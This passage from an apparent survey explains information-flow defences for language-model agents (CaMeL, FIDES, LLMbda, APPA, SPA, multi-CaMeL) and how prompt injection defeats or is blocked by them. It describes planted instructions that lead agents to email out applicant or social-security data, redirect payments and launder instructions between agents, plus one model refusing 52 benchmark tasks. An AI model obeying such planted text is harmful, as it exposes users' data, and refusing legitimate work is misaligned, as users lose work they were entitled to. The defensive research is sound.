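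Denning proposed having a compiler find variables that a skipped branch could have changed and insert instructions that raise their labels. Garby and colleagues instead stop the run when it tries to change something public inside a branch that depends on a secret. Fenton's program would then stop whenever *a* is false, so the only remaining leak is whether the run finishes. Garby and colleagues found the same gap in CaMeL, a recent defence for language-model agents.

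Tracking can also detect a leak too late to prevent it. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it out in a single call. A monitor that checks only the labels before the call would allow it, because no confidential data has been read yet. Their system uses the tool's declared behaviour to predict the label the call would produce before it runs, then checks the actual result before it enters the context.

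A static checker can't fully check an ordinary agent, because the agent's model decides on each step only after seeing the result of the last one. Girrens and Wang avoid this problem by having the model write a complete plan before any tool runs, in a restricted language that makes every dependency visible. Their system, SPA, checks the plan and then executes it without changes. A routine for a protocol document is also written before it runs. If the model wrote the routine in a language the checker could analyse, a static checker could in principle find a path from the health condition to a "medical needs" field, even if no booking had used that field yet.

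### Deliberate exceptions

Full noninterference would make the travel assistant useless. It couldn't send the passport number to an airline or ask for flights on the user's free days, which depend on her calendar. Even a password check violates noninterference, since rejecting a wrong guess reveals something about the password. Useful systems therefore need *declassification*, the deliberate release of information that its label would otherwise restrict.

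If the booking agent's messages can determine which item the assistant declassifies, a rule meant for passport numbers may end up releasing the health condition. *Robust declassification*, which Sabelfeld and Myers attribute to Zdancewic and Myers, requires that an attacker who can influence the system learn no more than one who only observes it. The travel assistant should therefore determine what to release, and to whom, from the user's request before reading anything from the seller.

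Kravchenko and colleagues distinguish two ways of making an exception. An authority, which may be the user or a fixed rule, can approve one exact call. This approval doesn't change the labels or carry over to later calls. Alternatively, a *sanitizer* can produce a less sensitive version of the data, for example by turning a hospital appointment into "not free on Tuesday". They acknowledge that allowing these exceptions means giving up noninterference. The remaining guarantee is only that an authority approved every exception and the system recorded it.

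*Endorsement* is the equivalent for integrity, a deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. To pay the booking company, the assistant must endorse the price and account number, because they come from the booking agent and the payment tool accepts only trusted data. Girrens and Wang tested strict integrity rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks with planted attacks. With SPA's flow checks on, the success rate of one type of attack fell to zero, but utility without attacks also dropped from 53.0% to 29.0%. Utility dropped mainly because the checks rejected plans that used outside data in actions requiring trusted inputs, as many legitimate tasks do.

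A designer can make endorsement safer by limiting the possible values. Garby and colleagues give the example of an agent that sorts an untrusted email into one of *n* fixed categories and then treats the category as trusted. The sender controls at most log₂ *n* bits, so a choice among eight room types would give a hostile hotel at most three bits of influence. The hotel could still get the assistant to pick the wrong room, but it couldn't insert an instruction or a new account number. This doesn't work for bank accounts, because a list of permitted accounts helps only if someone has already vetted the payee.

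### Labels in a model's context

So far, the travel assistant has been a conventional program that keeps its values separate, so an analyst can see that the sum of *a* and *b* doesn't depend on *d*. Nobody can reliably establish this for a language model, because anything in its context may influence everything it writes afterwards. The safe approach is to label the whole context with the join of all the labels in it, and to give every output that same label.

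Restrictions then build up quickly in the context. In the table, the assistant starts with the user's request and reads two ordinary items. The limits on sinks are the same as before.

| What the model has read | Context label | Message to the booking agent | Change to the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | {} | Allowed | Allowed |
| + the booking agent's fares | {U} | Allowed | Refused |
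| + the user's calendar | {S, U} | Refused | Refused |

After two reads, the assistant can neither answer the seller nor enter the flight in the calendar. The monitor then blocks every message, even one that asks only about suitcases, because it can't determine whether the calendar influenced the wording.

This problem predates language models. Denning describes Rotenberg's 1974 Privacy Restriction Processor, in which a process carried the join of the labels of everything it had read, and that label never went down. Sabelfeld and Myers call this rise *label creep* and consider it the reason run-time labelling was too restrictive for general use. A conventional program can at least label each variable separately, whereas a model's context has only one label for everything in it.

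In Garby and colleagues' system, code that a model writes also runs with the label of the conversation that produced it. If the travel assistant's model wrote a routine after reading a stranger's protocol document, everything the routine did would count as untrusted, so the routine could not update the calendar without an endorsement.

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that once a context's label blocks a release, no further reading will unblock it. Trying again in the same conversation doesn't help either, since the earlier material is still in the context. Some researchers instead estimate which inputs influenced an output and apply only those inputs' labels. This permits more actions, but the protection is only as reliable as the estimate, which could fail if an attacker's text has a subtle effect.

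A designer can also keep some data out of the context the model uses to make decisions. The agent defences CaMeL and FIDES have a separate model read untrusted text and return values that the main model can pass to tools without reading them. The travel assistant's main model could then direct a booking without seeing the seller's messages, although the fare it passes to the tool would still carry the label {U}.

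## What do information-flow controls built for language-model agents guarantee?

An agent whose main model reads everything soon becomes subject to the restrictions on all of that data. Information-flow controls for agents are therefore designed to keep restricted data away from the model that makes the decisions, while still letting that model direct how the data is handled. These systems differ in how carefully they track data, how much legitimate work they block, and how much of their protection has been proved.

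### Two models with different jobs

Most of these systems build on the *dual-LLM pattern*, which Willison proposed in 2023. A *planning model* reads the user's request and decides which tools to call, but never reads untrusted content. A *quarantined model* reads the untrusted content but can't call tools. Ordinary software passes material between them, and the planning model refers to a seller's message only by a variable name, such as `offer_1`.

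If the booking agent hides an instruction in its list of fares, the quarantined model may follow it. But that model has no mailbox, calendar or payment tool, so the worst it can do is return a wrong answer. The planning model never receives the instruction.

The pattern protects the choice of actions but not the data those actions use. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send her passport number to the airline, and the quarantined model extracts the airline's address from a message. A hostile message can supply a different address. The assistant would then send the passport number to that address, even though it followed the plan correctly.

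### CaMeL: a plan in code and tags on every value

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL in 2025 to close this gap. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program determines which tools run, in what order and under what conditions.
2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, executes the program and calls the tools. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model as if it were a function.
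3. The interpreter attaches *capability tags* to every value, which record where the value came from and who may read it. These tags are labels, so holding one doesn't grant access to anything.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a Python function that receives the tool, its arguments and their tags, and either allows or denies the call.

For the travel assistant, the tags might look like this.

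| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Airline address that the user typed | The user | Anyone |
| Address extracted from a seller's message | The booking agent | Anyone |
| Cheapest fare, picked by the quarantined model | The booking agent | Anyone |
| Passport number | The user's profile | The user and the airline |

A policy for the messaging tool could require that the recipient's address come from the user and that the recipient be permitted to read everything in the message. The assistant could then send the passport number to the address the user typed. The policy would block the address from the seller's message, even if the plan was what she wanted.

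Such policies can express more than a comparison of two labels, but Girrens and Wang point out that the protection depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool. If the developer restricts messages but forgets calendar invitations, the assistant could still put the passport number in an invitation to a stranger.

Python also makes the plans hard to analyse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists several features that cause this, including errors that redirect a program and a program's ability to inspect itself. It recommends a dedicated language for plans.

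### FIDES: hiding values inside the agent loop

CaMeL's planning model writes its program before it knows what the tools will return. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the last result. FIDES labels each piece of data with its permitted readers and a level of trust, and it labels the model's context too.

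When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the context. If a field would make the context more restricted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The other fields stay visible. The model then has three ways to use the variable:

- It can pass the variable to another tool. FIDES inserts the contents just before the call, and they keep their own label.
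- It can ask a quarantined model a question about the contents. The answer goes into a new variable.
- It can open the variable and read it, in which case the context takes on the variable's label.

FIDES checks a policy before each tool call. It labels the decision to make a call and its arguments separately, so a policy can require that only trusted data determine a message's recipient while allowing untrusted text in the body. The travel assistant could then forward a seller's itinerary to the user's partner without letting the seller choose who receives it.

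Some tasks require the main model to learn something from untrusted text before it can continue. For example, if the booking agent asks a question, the assistant needs to know whether it concerns dates, luggage or rooms. FIDES can limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a fixed list, and record that limit in the label. A policy may then let the main model act on the answer, since a yes or no can hardly carry an instruction. This exception is optional, and Costa and colleagues left it out of their tests.

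#### What the FIDES theorem covers

Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking in this kind of loop can enforce *explicit secrecy*. Take the steps that an agent followed in one run, starting from data *d₁*, and let *g* be the combined effect of those steps on all stored data, including anything an outsider can see. Explicit secrecy requires:

> for every *d₂*: if *d₁* =L *d₂*, then *g*(*d₁*) =L *g*(*d₂*)

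Here =L again means that two sets of data agree on everything public. The formula resembles noninterference, but it applies the same steps to both sets. Under noninterference, the agent could choose its steps anew for each set, and any visible difference in that choice would count as a leak.

Explicit secrecy permits leaks through the assistant's choices. Suppose the assistant reserves the first fare within the user's budget ceiling. The reservation contains only the seller's own offer number, so no secret flows into it directly, but a seller who sees the assistant pass over $950 and reserve $880 can estimate the ceiling.

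Costa and colleagues deliberately chose a property weaker than full noninterference, which they argue would essentially prevent an agent from calling any tool with publicly visible effects after calling one that may read a secret.

The theorem also treats the model as deterministic. FIDES treats its tool descriptions as trusted, an assumption that doesn't fit an agent card from a stranger. By default, it labels the user's request as public, so if she includes her budget ceiling, the developer has to change that label to protect it.

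#### What FIDES costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 legitimate tasks in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its policy checks off and none with them on. These counts exclude attacks that the researchers reviewed by hand and judged unsuccessful, such as those AgentDojo counted as successes even though a policy had blocked the call.

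The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed about 50% of tasks on average across the four settings, compared with 42% for an ordinary agent under the same kind of checks and 84% for one with no checks. Costa and colleagues describe the loss of utility as modest, but their lowest figure, 6.3%, comes from a comparison that used a stronger model, o1, with the policy checks off. That model used the variables better, and FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks when running it with the checks on.

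Many of the remaining failures were intended. For example, some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which an integrity policy is designed to prevent.

The zero attack rate depends on favourable labels. AgentDojo doesn't include labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. Developers of real assistants don't know which fields attackers will use. The travel tasks also never put confidentiality at risk, so they provide little evidence about whether FIDES could book a trip while protecting a passport number.

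Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. This version treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public. If the travel assistant's developer forgot to label the tool that fetches the seller's replies, those replies could influence a payment. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead.

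### LLMbda: a proof that covers generated code

The FIDES theorem covers one fixed loop. CaMeL runs any program its planning model writes, but it has no comparable theorem. Garby and colleagues wanted a proof that covers arbitrary agent programs, including those that generate and run code.

The LLMbda language lets a programmer *fork* a conversation, which makes a temporary copy for one subtask, or *clear* it, which empties it. To read a seller's message, a program can fork the conversation, clear the copy and ask its question there. Only the answer comes back, with the label {U}, and the main conversation never contains the message. The language has no built-in division into two models, so a program can reproduce the dual-LLM pattern or use a different arrangement, and the same proof applies.

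Every value has a label, and so does the conversation. The proof establishes termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, the property from the previous section. For any two versions of a secret, this property requires a third set of probabilities, each at least as large as the corresponding probability under either version.

Garby and colleagues construct that third set by defining a second version of the language. This version skips a computation as soon as the computation's label becomes too secret for the observer, and substitutes an empty value. They show that it produces each public result at least as often as the original does. Because it never uses the secrets, it behaves identically for any two inputs that differ only in their secrets, so its probabilities serve as the third set for both inputs.

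Garby and colleagues' proof holds even if the model writes hostile code. They wrote it in Lean, a system in which a computer checks every step. The theorems apply directly to the interpreter that runs their agent, which is also written in Lean, so there is less room for the software to differ from the design.

A second theorem shows that endorsing data can make it trusted but can't make a secret public. For example, when the travel assistant endorses a seller's price so that it can pay, nothing the seller wrote can cause that endorsement to make a secret public.

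Neither theorem covers mistakes in the tool library, whose developer still has to label each data source correctly and check labels at every sensitive sink. In the current model, all data sources are inside the program, so connecting to live outside services would need further work.

#### Flows that CaMeL misses

Garby and colleagues criticise CaMeL for failing to track some information flows. One arises from the skipped branch in Fenton's program. When a secret condition makes the plan skip an assignment, CaMeL leaves the variable's label public, so the policy can allow a later message that depends on the variable.

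Another gap is in the ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter. When a plan fails, the loop requests a new one and starts again without carrying over any labels. Automatic restarts of this kind can leak a secret bit by bit. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's designers recognised the problem and censor what the loop passes on, but this gives no formal guarantee. The designers called a formal treatment of CaMeL a "crucial direction" for future work.

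These examples show that CaMeL doesn't provide noninterference, but they don't show that outsiders can easily exploit this. The planning model writes the program from the user's trusted request, so a seller can't insert a branch that leaks. The program might still contain such a branch by chance, because "If the fare is above the ceiling, ask for a discount" is a natural instruction in a travel plan.

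Their objection to FIDES is that someone reviewing a particular run can't tell whether a value that got through was an intended release or a leak, because FIDES explicitly excludes information that flows through the agent's choices and allows exceptions for values drawn from a small set of possibilities.

#### Tests on banking tasks

Garby and colleagues built an agent in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The agent first practises its plan on invented data, so it can make mistakes and revise its code without reading anything untrusted. It then writes the final plan for the real account. They also ran CaMeL on two of the same models. The table covers three repetitions of 16 tasks. CaMeL's totals are lower because some of its attack runs didn't finish.

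| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMbda agent | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| LLMbda agent | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| LLMbda agent | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
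| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Only two of 1,296 attacks on the LLMbda agent succeeded, and the agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies turned off. Turning the policies on roughly halved CaMeL's utility.

That doesn't mean a provably sound system sacrifices less utility. The LLMbda agent enforced less strict versions of only some of CaMeL's policies, and its planning model could endorse untrusted data. Without endorsement, it completed 30 of 48 runs with Qwen3.7-plus and 26 with MiMo-v2.5. The runs covered only 16 different tasks, and the margins of error are around 20 percentage points.

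The attack figures show more about planning in advance than about label tracking. Even with its policies turned off, CaMeL stopped more than 99% of the attacks that ran to completion. In 97 of the 144 task-attack combinations, the attacker needed a tool call or file that a plan for the user's task would never include.

Both successful attacks on the LLMbda agent exploited the same task, in which the user asks the agent to make a payment described in a file. The attacker replaces the file's contents, and the plan endorses the file because the user said to follow it. Garby and colleagues report that one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was the same case. Label tracking can establish that the payment details came from the file, but not whether the bill is genuine. The only label-based remedy is to forbid all payments based on files.

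### Recovering from a blocked call

An assistant that stops at every forbidden flow would fail to book many trips. APPA, a system by Kravchenko and colleagues in which an authority can approve individual calls, returns a list of permitted next steps when it blocks a call. Depending on which rule failed, the agent might complete a missing step, request approval for that exact call, have a trusted tool remove the sensitive part of the data, or move the risky reading to a separate branch.

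Suppose the assistant needs information from a seller's web page, and afterwards has to write to the user's calendar, which accepts only trusted data. Reading the page in the main conversation would make that conversation untrusted. In APPA, the assistant can do this instead:

1. It specifies the form of the answer, for example a price below $5,000, whether the ticket is refundable, and the number of bags.
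2. It starts a *child branch*, which receives a copy of the conversation and its current label.
3. The child reads the page, and only the child's label changes.
4. APPA checks that the child's answer has the specified form, then passes the answer back and discards the child's conversation.

The child inherits the parent's label so an agent can't escape its restrictions by opening a new branch. The form can't include free text, which makes it hard for the page to pass an instruction to the parent. But a manipulated child can still report that a ticket is refundable when it isn't. The answer remains untrusted unless the organisation running APPA has decided to trust answers of that form. Discarding the branch doesn't undo anything the child did outside the conversation, such as sending a message.

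APPA treats unlabeled tools more cautiously than Microsoft's version of FIDES does. Results from these tools have an unknown label, and the agent can work with them until a sensitive action depends on that label. APPA then either determines the label through a registered procedure or blocks the action.

Kravchenko and colleagues ran APPA with three models on AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks, and on Bench-Corp, 20 office workflows. None of the attacks succeeded in 1,320 runs. The agents completed 64% to 77% of the AgentThreatBench tasks and 87% to 91% of the Bench-Corp workflows, depending on the model and prompt. When the researchers ran Bench-Corp with permissive policies, which left the agent unprotected, 30.0% to 39.5% of the attacks succeeded.

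Much of the agent's utility came from recovery. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent completed 88% of Bench-Corp tasks. The completion rate was 56.5% without child branches and 35.0% without the suggested ways forward. No attacks succeeded in either reduced version.

In the same tests, two configurations of FIDES completed 36% to 46% of Bench-Corp tasks and let 26% to 35% of attacks succeed. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote those configurations themselves, and the policies lacked rules that the tasks depend on, such as exactly which recipient may receive a document. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well FIDES would do with suitable policies.

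### Using earlier results without rereading them

Flow control within one conversation doesn't protect an assistant that keeps notes between conversations. The assistant might save a seller's quote on Monday, and on Tuesday the user might say "book the flight we discussed yesterday". If the planning model reads the saved quote, any instruction in it can take effect then, as in the stored email attacks that Das and colleagues tested.

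Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, checks a complete plan before running it. It stores each result as a value, a label and a description. The planning model receives only the description, such as "list of fares to Lisbon", which it wrote before any tool ran. The plan can retrieve the value later by reference, and the value keeps its original label, so an untrusted value remains untrusted.

To test this, Girrens and Wang turned AgentDojo's tasks into sequences of requests. With flow checks on, 0.2% of attacks succeeded, but utility fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. They had found a similar loss on single requests, mainly for the same reason. The storage worked well. When a later request needed an existing saved result, the agent retrieved it in 95.4% of cases without flow checks and 89.9% with them.

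SPA can also hide tool descriptions from the planning model, which might help against hostile agent cards. In this mode, a model first describes hypothetical tools that would meet the user's request, and the planning model writes a plan that uses them. Another stage then matches them to installed tools. But the matching often fails, and SPA abandons the request if it finds no suitable tool.

### Checking a whole plan in advance

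CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, so it may detect a forbidden step only after completing most of a long task. It also has no natural way to express a rule about a whole run, such as a requirement that the assistant eventually cancel any reservation the user doesn't confirm.

CaMeLoT adds a check before CaMeL runs anything. It converts the plan into a *finite-state machine*, a map of the points the program can reach and the possible steps between them. It then uses an existing tool, the model checker nuXmv, to test rules against every path through the map. A rule for the travel assistant might be:

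> AG(send_passport ⇒ fare_confirmed)

AG means "at every point on every path", so the rule requires that whenever the plan sends the passport number, the user has already confirmed the fare. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path as a counterexample. CaMeLoT describes the counterexample in plain language to the planning model, which can then revise the plan.

The map simplifies the program, for example by assuming that a loop might stop or continue after any repetition. This keeps possible violations in the map but can lead CaMeLoT to reject a safe plan. CaMeL's own policies still handle facts that emerge only during a run, such as who may read a particular value.

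Girrens and Wang would object to letting the planning model revise a rejected plan. SPA gives its model only one attempt, because a model that receives feedback could keep changing an unsafe plan until the checker accepts it. Nikolaou and colleagues consider the feedback useful because another plan may satisfy the policy. CaMeLoT's planning model receives the feedback before any tool has run, so a seller's messages can't have influenced it. Repeated attempts are then mainly a problem if the rules have gaps, because the model may settle on a plan that follows their wording but defeats their purpose.

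### What is proved and what is only measured

These systems offer different kinds of assurance, and some of it applies only to a single plan.

| System | What its designers have proved or check formally | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | No theorem comparable to those below | Known flows through skipped branches and retries |
| FIDES | Explicit secrecy for one agent loop | What outsiders infer from the agent's choices |
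| LLMbda | Noninterference for every program in the language | Information revealed by whether a run finishes |
| APPA | A call that fails a release rule runs only with recorded approval | Whether the approval was wise |
| SPA | Each accepted plan obeys the flow rules | Whether the tools match their declared labels |
| CaMeLoT | Each accepted plan obeys the stated rules in a simplified model | Facts known only during the run |

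These controls all depend on information that people supply. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) lists what such mechanisms rely on, including accurate labels, a reliable record of where data came from, sound rules for releasing it, and a proper authority for exceptions. None of these conditions can be verified by a mathematical proof.

The tests can't establish that labels and policies will be correct in practice, because researchers chose them for tasks they had already seen. The tests measured how many attacks succeeded and how much work the agents completed, but not how often an ordinary developer would label a new tool correctly. Attack success rates also depend on the model. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests partly because current frontier models resisted its attacks without any added defence. An attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo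 may therefore be due to the model as much as the flow control.

Flow control can enforce a rule that the travel assistant may send the passport number only to the airline, even if a hotel's booking agent persuades the assistant to share it. The user or the designer has to choose that rule. If the user allows the hotel to read her health record so that it can prepare a room, the hotel's agent may also receive her diagnosis. To prevent this, the designer would have to store "needs a step-free room" as a separate item with its own label.

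## Does protection hold when one agent passes work to another?

An assistant may consist of several agents. The travel assistant could have a coordinator that has one agent make calendar entries and another write to sellers. CaMeL protects a single agent by having it write its plan before it reads anything untrusted. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that a team isn't secure even if every agent in it runs CaMeL, because one agent can turn a stranger's text into another agent's instructions.

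### Control-flow integrity for a tree of agents

The agent teams in the study form a tree. The user talks only to the orchestrator, the agent at the top. Each agent can call the agents directly below it as tools, and a called agent treats its caller as its user. Answers return to the caller like any other tool result.

The security property in question is *control-flow integrity*. An agent's control flow is which tools it calls and in what order. An agent or a team has control-flow integrity if it keeps to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The plan may contain conditions, so a tool's result can determine which planned steps run, but the result can't add new steps.

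A single CaMeL agent has this property if its instructions come from its user. In a team, only the orchestrator gets instructions directly from the user. The other agents' instructions come from another agent, which may have copied outside text into those instructions.

### How a planted instruction gets through

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the problem using three agents: an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent that could send Slack messages and emails. All three ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user asked them to send a colleague a summary of all job applicants' details on Slack, but an attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the details to an outside address.

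| Agent | What it did | Did its planning model read the planted text? |
|---|---|---|
| Database agent | Fetched the records and returned them as a stored value | No |
| Orchestrator | Had its quarantined model summarise the records, then inserted the summary into a request | No |
| Notification agent | Read the request, summary included, as its user's instruction | Yes |

The attack did not change the plans that the database agent and the orchestrator followed, but it added a step to the notification agent's plan that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers call this *boundary laundering*, because data that one agent treats as untrusted becomes a trusted instruction when it reaches the next. The travel assistant would have the same problem if its coordinator pasted a seller's booking confirmation into a request to the calendar agent.

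They ran CaMeL without any data policies, since a failure of control-flow integrity alone shows that the protection doesn't carry over to the team. A policy in the notification agent might not have helped anyway, because without a way to pass capability tags between agents, the summary would look like something the user had typed.

### Team attacks that CaMeL does stop

Running CaMeL in each agent still blocks attacks that must change the plan of the first agent to read the planted text. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built such an attack on a similar team in *OMNI-LEAK*. Their database agent could open a private table of social security numbers only when a privileged user was asking. The attacker planted text in a public table and waited for a privileged user to ask an innocent question that required reading that table. The database agent then fetched the private numbers and got the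 orchestrator to have them emailed out. The access control didn't prevent this because it was designed to check only who was asking.

With GPT-4.1 mini in every role, this attack succeeded about once every 7 to 9 queries, even when the attacker didn't know the database's structure. No such attack succeeded with Claude Sonnet 4 in every role. But when Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the other agents, attacks succeeded about once every 6 to 16 queries, because the weaker model had paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that kept the stronger model from detecting its purpose.

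Peters-Gill and colleagues repeated the attack with CaMeL in each agent, and it failed in all five trials. This is weak evidence, because an attack that works 45% of the time would still fail five times in a row about one time in 20. CaMeL's design is better evidence. The attack works only if the database agent adds a query for the private table, and a CaMeL agent commits to its queries before it reads any records.

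### The general result

Boundary laundering isn't peculiar to the applicant example. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that a team of two or more agents lacks control-flow integrity whenever at least one of its tools returns untrusted data, even if every agent has the property individually. The proof assumes that the agents are flexible in two ways:

- For any tool an agent has, some instruction leads the agent to call that tool and return the result.
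- For any two of an agent's tools, some instruction leads the agent to call one and use its result in a call to the other. "Tools" here include the agents below it, and both calls may go to the same one.

If the agent with the untrusted tool has another agent below it, some instruction will make it read the untrusted data and include that data in a request to the lower agent. If there is only an agent above it, that agent can ask for the data and then send it back in a second request. In both cases, the agent that receives the request containing the data writes its plan from untrusted data.

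The assumption is mild, because people build such teams so that agents can use one another's results. The proof doesn't apply to a team whose agents can exchange only fixed requests, but such a team would be much less useful. The proof shows that at least one instruction exposes the team, but not how many ordinary requests do, or how often the receiving model would obey instructions planted by an attacker.

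### Multi-CaMeL: separate channels for instructions and data

Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, *multi-CaMeL*, splits each request between agents into two parts. One is a message in plain language, which the receiving agent's planning model reads. The other is a set of named values, which that model doesn't see. In the travel assistant, a request to the calendar agent would work like this:

1. The coordinator writes the message "Add the flight in `booking` to the calendar" and attaches the seller's confirmation as the value `booking`.
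2. The interpreter checks that the message doesn't depend on the output of any tool. If it does, the request can't go out.
3. The calendar agent's planning model reads the message and writes a program that will fetch `booking` when it runs.
4. The program fetches the confirmation, which still has the capability tags that record its source and permitted readers.

The check in step 2 is enough to give the whole team control-flow integrity. Each agent writes its plan from trusted text only, so replacing every call to another agent in the orchestrator's plan with that agent's own plan produces a team plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Keeping the tags, as in step 4, lets policies apply across agents. If only the airline may read the passport number, that restriction still applies after the coordinator passes the number to the messaging agent.

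*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes an agent, ELBA, that receives answers from lower-level agents as labelled values. ELBA can pass these values to a tool without reading them. A lower-level agent may call tools itself, but once it has read untrusted data, the flow rules restrict those calls.

### Attack results

To test multi-CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents. Their version, MultiAgentDojo, divides the tools in each setting among two to four specialist agents under an orchestrator. The travel setting, for example, has separate agents for hotels, restaurants and car rental. The table shows how many of 949 attacks succeeded for each model and set-up.

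| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The difference between 0.2% and 0.0% comes from about nine successful attacks in 4,745, all against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of those models, the margins of error of the two CaMeL set-ups overlap, so the counts alone are weak evidence that multi-CaMeL is safer. Stronger evidence is that all of these attacks were cases of boundary laundering, the fault multi-CaMeL removes.

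The 0.2% figure is also a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. The planted texts come from a benchmark for single agents. Laundering works only if the task happens to carry such a text into another agent's request and the receiving model obeys it. An attacker who knew how a team divided its work could target such tasks, as in the applicant example. But that example is a single constructed case, so it doesn't show how common these tasks are.

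Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result may be due to the particular attacks in the benchmark, since participants in a large public competition found attacks that worked on every frontier model included.

### The cost in completed tasks

The next table shows the share of MultiAgentDojo's 97 legitimate tasks that each team completed when there was no attack. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks, so its row covers only the other 45.

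| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Stronger models lose less performance under the restrictions. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the further drop in task completion from using multi-CaMeL instead of CaMeL in each agent as generally modest. That is true for Claude Fable 5, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost another 13 to 16 percentage points. Even GPT-5.5's completion rate was about 21 points lower than without any CaMeL.

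On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, the additional loss averaged only 3.2 points. The total loss ranged from 8 points for GPT-5.5 to 37.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Claude Fable 5 lost about 20, so the loss was only loosely related to model strength.

Most failures happened because an agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. Some happened when a lower-level agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one, and the agent above continued without detecting the substitution. A travel assistant could book a hotel for the wrong weekend this way, even with no attacker involved.

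### What untrusted data can still change

Under multi-CaMeL, untrusted data can still determine which of the plan's existing branches runs, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call *branch steering*. Suppose the travel plan is to book a fare if it is refundable and otherwise to ask the user. A seller who falsely describes the fare as refundable gets the booking. The seller can't add a step that emails out the user's calendar, but if one of the plan's branches already shares sensitive data, the seller has a way to trigger that branch.

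Control-flow integrity is therefore weaker than the noninterference that Garby and colleagues proved for LLMbda. Under noninterference, a seller's text couldn't affect the assistant's visible actions unless someone had endorsed it. Control-flow integrity also doesn't restrict which values go into a planned step, such as the address that receives the passport number. Restricting those values requires a data policy, and the tests didn't include one.

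Multi-CaMeL also inherits CaMeL's failure to track some dependencies that arise from skipped branches, so the current software may sometimes fail to detect that a message depends on untrusted data. Multi-CaMeL doesn't inherit the leak through repeated attempts, because it never retries a failed plan.

### Agents that tell one another too much

Agents can also expose private data to one another without any planted instruction. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) identifies seven channels through which data can spread in a team of agents: final outputs, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool results, shared memory, logs and saved files. The researchers measured final outputs, messages and memory on a large scale.

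The benchmark has 1,000 invented scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario gives the agents 29 private fields, of which the task requires three. Any other field that appears in a channel counts as a leak. Five models ran each scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with one worker. The table shows the share of 4,979 paired runs that had at least one leak.

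| Channel | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | None exist | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | Not used | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

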